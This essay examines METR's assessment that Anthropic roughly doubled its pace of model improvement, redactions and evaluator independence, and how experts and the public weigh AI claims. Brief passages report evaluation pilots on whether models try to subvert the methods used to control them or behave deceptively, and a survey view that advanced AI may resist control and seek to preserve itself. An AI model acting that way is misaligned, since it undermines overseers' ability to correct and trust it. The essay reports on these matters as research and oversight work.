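METR studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators were at the company from 12 August to 29 October and together worked the hours of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount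 and the use of AI.

They also learned when each unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees, so they could put it on the same timeline as the public ones. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR did not try the unreleased models itself and had not asked to.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most, but not all, of its team agreed on this estimate.

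The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

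The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the trend for its models alone could be the better guide to real ability. Nobody can tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

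METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. The interviews were inconclusive. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR understood that AI alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

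### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could not describe in public, including key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

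An outside statistician can still work with the benchmark graph. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, had Claude redraw it without METR's trend lines and with different selections of models. A single jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fitted the data quite well. On METR's trend, scores now rise by about 29 points a year, up from an implied 15 or so. If dprkay's line started from the same earlier pace, scores would now rise by about 25 points a year. That is still a large acceleration, but part of the past year's gain would be a jump that may not happen again.

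Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit, as well as the analysis behind METR's finding that no bottleneck was holding progress back. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. An economist who studies research productivity could probably say something useful about the bottleneck analysis, but would need to see it first.

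Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, Brinsa reports. This is plausible, since a good explanation of why Anthropic sped up would also help its competitors do so. But outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions were needed to prevent that. METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

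Cotra had described a standard for this in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only verdicts, nobody can distinguish a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company. The most important conclusions in the Anthropic assessment fall well short of this standard.

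Even so, inside access gave METR figures that no outsider could have found. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of 2. The private version, which METR was allowed to read, gave a central estimate just below 2. It said the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that a factor above 2 was plausible. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

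According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

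### From a speed-up to a date

METR measured a rate of progress, and other people used it to estimate how soon AI could take over AI research. Cotra began by asking how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose the two normally contribute equally and compute keeps growing at its old rate. Methods must then improve three times as fast for the total to double:

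½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2

Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In her simple model, labour and experimental computing power matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of their product. If computing power is fixed, researchers must do four to nine times as much work to find improvements two to three times as fast. Ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so she settles on roughly ten times as much work.

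Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that their best internal model made them about 12 times as fast, but this agreement with the calculation is weaker evidence than it seems. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and in its own 2025 trial, developers thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The calculation also magnifies any error in the starting figure. If compute and methods contribute equally, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes a range of about 2.6 to 25 for labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. An average poll answer of 5 or 20 would also have fallen within that range.

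METR's report was the biggest single reason why the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, now expects AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the replacement of human researchers:

| Method | Predicted date |
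|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods rely on one company's figures, so an error in those figures would affect several methods at once. The February 2027 date comes from simulated histories in which AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In a typical one of these histories, AI has the research judgement of a median human researcher by September, which is a strong assumption. The date moves later if the group also assumes that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

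METR's low figure would not suggest explosive growth. If progress is 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.24 times as fast, which is hardly more than the 1.2 that the group tried for May.

Another reason for caution is that the group's earlier model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance. Suppose the group had kept trusting that model, and a real speed-up of this size made METR four times as likely to report a doubling. METR's report would then have raised the probability from 4% to only about 14%. To expect AI researchers in 2027, the group had to conclude that its old model was wrong, as well as accept METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake and found several candidates, but reached no strong conclusion about which was responsible.

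There are still good reasons to revise one's view. METR had better evidence than anyone outside Anthropic, and Mowshowitz says its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If AI is already helping to build better AI, that help should increase, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent this.

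Mowshowitz changed his forecasts only slightly, because he had already taken seriously insiders' warnings that their private information pointed to short timelines. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate that the speed-up was a factor of at least 1.5. His complaint is reasonable, but many people had discounted those warnings because they came from companies with something to sell. METR gave them an estimate from people with no shares in Anthropic. That estimate is strong evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, weaker evidence that AI is the main cause, and still weaker evidence that general AI will arrive in any particular year.

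### Who may publish, redact or delay

On 15 October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Six METR employees have desks, Anthropic equipment and access to the company's internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto, although Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

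In September, Sam Altman had also promised employee-level access at OpenAI. On 16 November the company announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six Apollo staff will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

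NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is glad that credible organisations are getting any access, but agrees that the pilots don't meet the promise.

The agreed scopes also limit what the pilots can contribute to debates about AGI. They cover alignment, safeguards and monitoring, so the pilots are unlikely to show whether OpenAI's progress has sped up as Anthropic's has. Reporting delays matter more when progress is fast. If a company is moving at twice its old pace, a report published three months late misses as much progress as the company used to make in six months.

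Apollo did secure the especially useful right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, an outsider who read a reassuring report could not tell whether the evaluators had found nothing or had not been able to look. METR used a similar right to disclose that Anthropic had dropped an agreed check partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check covered how the company divided its computing power between improving models and making them safe.

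Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. METR's assessment is hard to repeat because another team would need Anthropic's permission to see the same data.

### Who gains from which claim

Company leaders can gain from promising rapid progress because such promises attract customers, staff and investors. Chan and Huamani note that Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest stock market debut ever when METR's report came out. Warnings can help a company too. Calling for a slowdown can make its product sound powerful and worth buying, and regulation can be harder on smaller competitors. But a real slowdown would cost Anthropic money, so Amodei's call for one in September is not easy to explain as advertising.

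Companies can also have reason to understate their progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which includes a doubling of the earlier pace. A company near its own threshold has a reason to use the lower estimate, because crossing the threshold would increase the pressure to slow down. Someone who assumed that AI companies always overstate their progress would have adjusted the August figure in the wrong direction.

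The company was more forthcoming with investors, saying in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's report shows that the company had already met it. American investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, which makes it more reliable than an interview in one respect. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a filing doesn't show that the company considers the risk likely.

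Outside researchers have financial interests as well. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and relies on donations, and people who worry about AI are more likely to donate to an organisation that studies its dangers. AI companies have also given it free access and tokens, which at Anthropic it used mostly for data analysis. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Many university researchers are also tempted by free computing power or jobs from AI companies.

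Critics usually have less money at stake, but they have reputations to protect. It would be embarrassing for someone who built an audience by calling AI overhyped to announce that progress has doubled, or for someone who has spent years predicting an intelligence explosion to announce that progress has stalled. The AI Futures Project's best-known work has 2027 in its title, so METR's report moved its forecasts back towards a date the group was already famous for. The group deserves some credit for having previously moved its forecasts to later dates in public, even though that made its scenario look worse.

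Evaluators depend on companies for access, which may be the most serious conflict of interest. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would probably disqualify an accountant from auditing a company. METR is also small, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

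Gyges is right that METR lacks authority over Anthropic. It could report that Anthropic had dropped the check on computing power, but it could not make the company carry out the check. METR has, however, been more willing to criticise than Gyges's argument suggests. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared later, but called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. The criticism did not end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR much more access later that year. But one case can't show how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a major product.

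### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

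The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

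Outsiders can't decide between these accounts, because the evidence is in internal messages and policies. The accounts may also be partly compatible, since a researcher could break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needed to know. People would then disagree about whether the rule was reasonable. Technical expertise would help judge whether the information was important for safety, while an employment lawyer could better judge whether the dismissals were fair.

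The firings may make other employees more cautious even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who isn't sure what the policy allows has a good reason to say less to an evaluator, and the evaluator may never learn what they left out. OpenAI's November protocols for its assessors cover discussions with employees and how to resolve disputes, which could help if employees trust them.

Leaving an AI company does not always free people to speak. Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those promises. Former employees must still keep company information confidential, so they can often say that they are worried, or that AGI is close, but not reveal the evidence that persuaded them.

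## How do experts, journalists and the public decide which claims to believe?

When a company keeps its evidence secret, everyone else has to decide how much to trust the people who have seen it. People often face a similar decision about published evidence, because few of them have the time or training to check it. The written reasons that LEAP's panelists give for their forecasts help show how experts deal with this problem.

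### LEAP panelists on the Millennium Prize Problems

In the summer of 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help solve one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert said 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, though, a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

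Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis's January 2025 remark that DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, was "close to solving" one of the problems and might do so within a year or 18 months. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier-Stokes. These panelists also cited AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its rising FrontierMath scores.

Panelists with low forecasts mostly didn't mention the remark, and some who did dismissed it as corporate talk. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A mathematician on the panel wrote that olympiad questions take gifted teenagers an afternoon and need only known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Many panelists with low forecasts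 also noted that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Those with high forecasts mostly didn't address that fact, so each side tended to ignore the other's best evidence rather than rebut it.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the LEAP study, says in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that some panelists may not have known about the remark. He turned the question into whether Hassabis was "a serious person", and says his answer influenced his forecast more than anything else. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median among experts and among superforecasters.

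OpenAI announced a solution to Navier-Stokes on 8 September 2026, roughly two months after the end of Hassabis's range. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the effort at 88 hours and the cost at $10 million or more. Hassabis was right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but a rival company announced a solution first. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that in November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier-Stokes result on the same day that Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Panelists who had thought AI would need an entirely new architecture were probably wrong, since language models did much of this work.

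But the panelists with low forecasts had also read the prize rules, which require at least two years to pass after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) calls the evaluation "deliberately unhurried". In December, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance", but said that mathematicians still had to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof.

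Mayland took "solved" to mean that the institute had accepted a solution, so he gave the 2027 deadline only a 2% chance. On that reading, the answer for 2027 will be "no", even though AI helped solve two of the problems in 2026. Todd's 7% for the same date would then be a good forecast, with a Brier score of about 0.005, but it would be a bad miss if the proofs themselves count. Two people who expect the same progress from AI can give very different forecasts if only one of them has read the rules.

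Thinking about a company's motives can also mislead forecasters. Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was the only benchmark in AI Digest's survey where the median forecast was far too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the reasons a few dozen respondents gave. Many had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others had not extended the existing trend.

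An expert's profession explains little about their forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and found statistically significant differences in only 32, when chance alone would produce about 20. Experts also seldom change their minds much. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among experts and superforecasters who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer on the ten-level scale of technologies.

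Written reasons are imperfect evidence of how people think. The experts' reasons averaged 92 words, and a panelist may choose a number first and look for arguments afterwards.

### Field's survey of AI experts

LEAP's experts differ little by profession, but AI researchers who worry about catastrophe may have read different things from their colleagues. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this by emailing 1,090 people who worked on machine learning or had studied it at graduate level. Of these, 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, and about ten were AI safety researchers.

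Respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. But 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

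Field also asked how well people knew certain technical terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that staying switched on and gaining resources would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Another was "scalable oversight", or methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among people who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

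Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, and safety researchers learn the terms at work. Knowing "instrumental convergence" was also only weakly correlated with rejecting the view that people overstate the risk. The correlation was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that ignorance of machine learning causes the worry.

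The groups disagreed about progress too. Only 27% of respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that beats the best human scientists at research. On a five-point scale of agreement, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and industry staff 2.29. Every average reported for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests only seven of them answered these questions. Most of the safety researchers also came from the fellowship programme that funded the study, so they may not be typical of safety researchers in general.

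### Experiments that change the speaker

To learn whether people believe a claim because of who makes it, researchers need an experiment in which different people hear the same claim from different speakers. Surveys can't show this. Field came fairly close to such an experiment by giving each respondent one of four texts at random. One was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and another by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who forecast rapid progress. The third was a well-known warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a *WIRED* article that didn't mention AGI.

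None of the texts had a statistically significant effect on people's views. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Even a large effect would have been hard to attribute to either the author or the argument, because Field changed both together.

Some respondents explained what had put them off. One compared an argument about increases in computing power to Ray Kurzweil's, which they already considered nonsense. Another wrote that if past trends predicted the future, they would have got rich investing in the stock market. Both seem to have judged the kind of argument more than the person making it.

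In 1951 the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss did separate the speaker from the argument, by giving students identical articles but naming different sources. One article discussed whether anyone could build a practical atomic submarine yet. On balance, over a third of the students moved towards its position when the supposed author was the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, but there was no net movement when the source was the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, trusted sources persuaded about three times as many students as distrusted ones. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source.

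Neither experiment tested a claim about when AGI will arrive, so they don't show whether people would believe the same date more readily from a professor than from the head of an AI company.

### Whom Americans trust

Survey researchers usually ask the public who should make decisions about AI, which is slightly different from asking whose claims they believe. Someone could accept what a company says about its model and still not want the company to write the rules.

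In a May 2026 poll of 1,501 American adults, 54% trusted independent scientists "a lot" or "some" to make decisions about AI, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). For Congress, the figure was 36%. The heads of AI companies were trusted a lot by 13% and not at all by 34%. Asked to choose between an AI company's chief executive and their own member of Congress on regulation, 34% chose the member of Congress, 26% chose the chief executive and 40% were unsure. Among the heaviest users of AI, 44% chose the chief executive and 34% the member of Congress. Using AI a lot may make people trust the companies more, or people who trust the companies may use AI more. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

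Other polls also put independent experts first, but their results for companies differ. Fathom (2025), a non-profit that wants independent experts to oversee AI, found that 56% of Americans trusted such experts to govern it, while 50% trusted technology companies and 35% the federal government. "Technology companies" probably sounds more appealing than "AI company CEOs". In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, scientific organisations and national regulators were people's first choices to decide how advanced AI develops, and developers came fourth.

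Americans view AI scientists less positively than climate scientists or scientists in general, according to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025). The main reason was a belief that AI scientists' work is causing unintended consequences. Political ideology predicted people's views of AI scientists much less well than their views of climate scientists.

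Trusting science also seems to make people more hopeful about AI, but not much less worried. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of those who gave science the most authority, 37% expected AI to be highly beneficial for society, compared with 18% of those who gave it the least. The two groups differed much less about risk, with 48% and 53% expecting AI to be highly risky.

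The best-known comparison of experts and the public comes from Pew Research Center surveys conducted in 2024 and published in April 2025. In them, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The two groups were much closer on trust. 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence that companies would develop AI responsibly. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), the public's share was still 59% in Pew's newest survey, while the share with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had risen from 62% to 67%.

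The gap between experts and the public depends heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about AI's effect over 20 years, and 57.5% of its experts expected a positive one, almost the same share as in Pew's survey. But 42% of its public sample also expected a positive effect, about two and a half times Pew's figure. It seems unlikely that so many Americans became optimistic in under two years, especially as 40% told Pew in 2026 that AI would make society worse.

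All these surveys are American. A 2025 study of 47 countries by Nicole Gillespie and colleagues, of the University of Melbourne and KPMG, suggests that results would differ elsewhere. In emerging economies 57% of people were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

### The AI literacy finding

In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Marketing*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel compared countries and ran six further studies, and found that people who scored lower on knowledge of AI were usually more willing to use it. They traced this to a feeling that AI is magical. A poem by a computer, for example, is more astonishing to someone who doesn't know how a language model produces text.

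The pattern weakened or reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as analysing test results. The studies measured willingness to use AI, not belief in forecasts, though journalists sometimes describe the finding as showing that ignorant people fall for AI hype. People with less knowledge tended to rate AI as less capable and less ethical, and found it more frightening, so they may be harder to convince that AGI is close.

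### Whom journalists quote

Most people hear claims about AI through social media and the news, and reporters choose whom to quote. In 2018 Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford studied 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about an industry product, announcement or initiative. A third of the people and organisations quoted or cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. The study covered only Britain, years before ChatGPT became famous, so the proportions may have changed. But companies probably still have the same advantage, because they announce things on a set day with a spokesperson ready, while a professor who doubts an announcement needs time to read it.

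Journalists found it unusually easy to decide whether to believe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, because they could wait a day for independent checks. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) called it "Huge news, if true" in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* and noted that Alpöge had written only that he believed he had a proof. Yates, a mathematician, also explained why a Lean proof deserved more confidence than a chatbot's approval and what experts still had to check. Three days later, after the checks, Euronews stated the result as fact in the headline of *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026).

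But the checks didn't cover who had done what, so reporters relied on Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) repeats his account that he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His account may well be accurate, but Lean can't confirm it, and a claim about how much AI can do without help depends on it.

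Readers often get such stories third-hand. Daily Baltic's article, for example, is an English summary of an Estonian radio commentary on announcements made in the United States. Even a researcher's own summary can leave out details. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that a Forecasting Research Institute blog post about AI overtaking the best human forecasters gave a very different account from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in whether AI overtakes them.

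### How officials find advisers

LEAP's organisers chose experts they thought policymakers would be most inclined to consult. These were highly cited scientists, prominent economists, important technical staff at AI companies and influential policy researchers. They did not need a good forecasting record to be chosen.

Studies of other fields suggest that officials look for more than prominence. In 2012 Abby Haynes and colleagues published interviews with Australian ministers, advisers and civil servants about how they chose public health researchers to consult. The officials found researchers through trusted colleagues and by reputation. They wanted people with integrity and competence, which included being practical and communicating well. They also valued commitment to the government's reforms. That commitment makes an adviser easier to work with, but selecting for it could exclude the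 people most likely to say that a policy rests on a mistaken forecast.

AI companies have another advantage, because officials need information that only the companies have. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy, mainly in the United States. Fifteen mentioned companies setting the agenda, nine mentioned them controlling the flow of information, and seven described officials deferring to people in industry because of their status. These are the impressions of a small group and don't show how often this influence changes a decision.

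Governments can limit such influence when they decide who may serve on advisory bodies. When the US Department of Homeland Security created an AI safety board in 2024, its 22 members included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By contrast, the United Nations recruited its scientific panel on AI through an open call, required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, and allowed no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 despite American opposition. The limit on shared employers keeps any one company from dominating, but leaves the panel with few people who have seen the newest models before their release.

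## How can a non-specialist weigh experts who disagree?

Governments can vet the experts they appoint to a panel. Most other people encounter experts one at a time, in an interview or an article, and then find that someone equally qualified has said the opposite. They usually can't settle the question themselves, so they need another way to decide whom to believe.

The philosopher John Hardwig thought that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the layperson doesn't have the expert's reasons. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) replies that people can have good grounds for thinking that an expert has good reasons without knowing what those reasons are. For example, someone who knows nothing about engines can still see that a mechanic's repairs last.

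### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a non-specialist could look at: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, the ratings qualified judges give them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A non-specialist can seldom check the technical steps of an argument but can watch how a debate goes. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other never does, this is some evidence that the first knows more. In AI, this test works well when anyone can check the objection. For example, Katja Grace pointed out that Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Anyone could see that she was right without knowing statistics, and Sotala conceded. The test works badly when the two sides don't respond to each other, as when LEAP's panelists mostly ignored each other's best evidence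 about the Millennium Prize Problems. Goldman also warned against giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, since a well-coached witness can produce them. His warning matters more now that anyone can get a polished rebuttal from a language model.

Degrees and prizes are ratings by qualified judges, and they certify narrower achievements than people often assume. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners accept. So if a field's accepted methods are poor at predicting dates, a non-specialist can't use its credentials to find people who predict them well.

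Experts' interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 5% of the reports sponsored by drug companies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations. Some of that gap may exist because companies sponsor research on drugs they already expect to do well. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because comparing its members doesn't reveal it. The AI field may have one, since company leaders and safety researchers disagree about a great deal, but both get more attention and money if people think AI is about to transform the world.

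Goldman thought track records might be the best evidence of all, but it is hard to see how someone who doesn't know the answers to a field's questions could tell whether an expert got them right. His solution is that some answers become obvious with time. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. Similarly, anyone can now check who predicted last year's benchmark scores, but nobody can yet check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035. Luck is also a bigger problem with AI forecasts than with many of Goldman's examples. A doctor who picks the right drug out of thousands is probably not guessing, but someone who correctly predicts whether AI will pass a test by December could be, because there are only two possible answers.

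*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic. It agrees with Goldman that laypeople have little hope of settling an expert dispute by judging the issue themselves, but doubts that trying to work out which expert to trust reliably leads them to better-justified beliefs. That seems right when laypeople know very little about the experts. But when a decision can't wait, even weak evidence about the experts is better than a guess.

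### Two endorsements from one source

Goldman objects to counting experts, which seems like the simplest method, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers would agree with the guru whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word.

The same thing happens less obviously when experts rely on one source. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that AI has doubled the pace of research at some company. The reader also thinks an expert who studies the evidence will endorse the claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. One endorsement then doubles the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. If another expert studies separate evidence and agrees, the odds double again to 4 to 4, or 50%. But if both experts are repeating the same report, and that report is as reliable as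 one expert's own study, the second endorsement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 33%.

| Number of endorsements | Probability if the experts are independent | Probability if they repeat one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 89% | 33% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 33% |

In general, let H be the claim, X one expert's endorsement and Y another's. Together they multiply the odds of H by

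[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The right-hand bracket is what Y adds. It equals 1, meaning Y adds nothing, whenever the second expert is as likely to follow the first when H is false as when it is true, even if that likelihood is only 40%. An expert who partly checks a colleague's work falls between one who simply follows and one who judges independently. If they would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, their endorsement raises the probability of the claim from 33% to 43%.

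Goldman concludes that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who follow one another. For example, he doesn't think creationists would deserve more belief than evolutionary scientists if creationists were the larger group. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that people should assume experts are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman doubted this, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same few colleagues.

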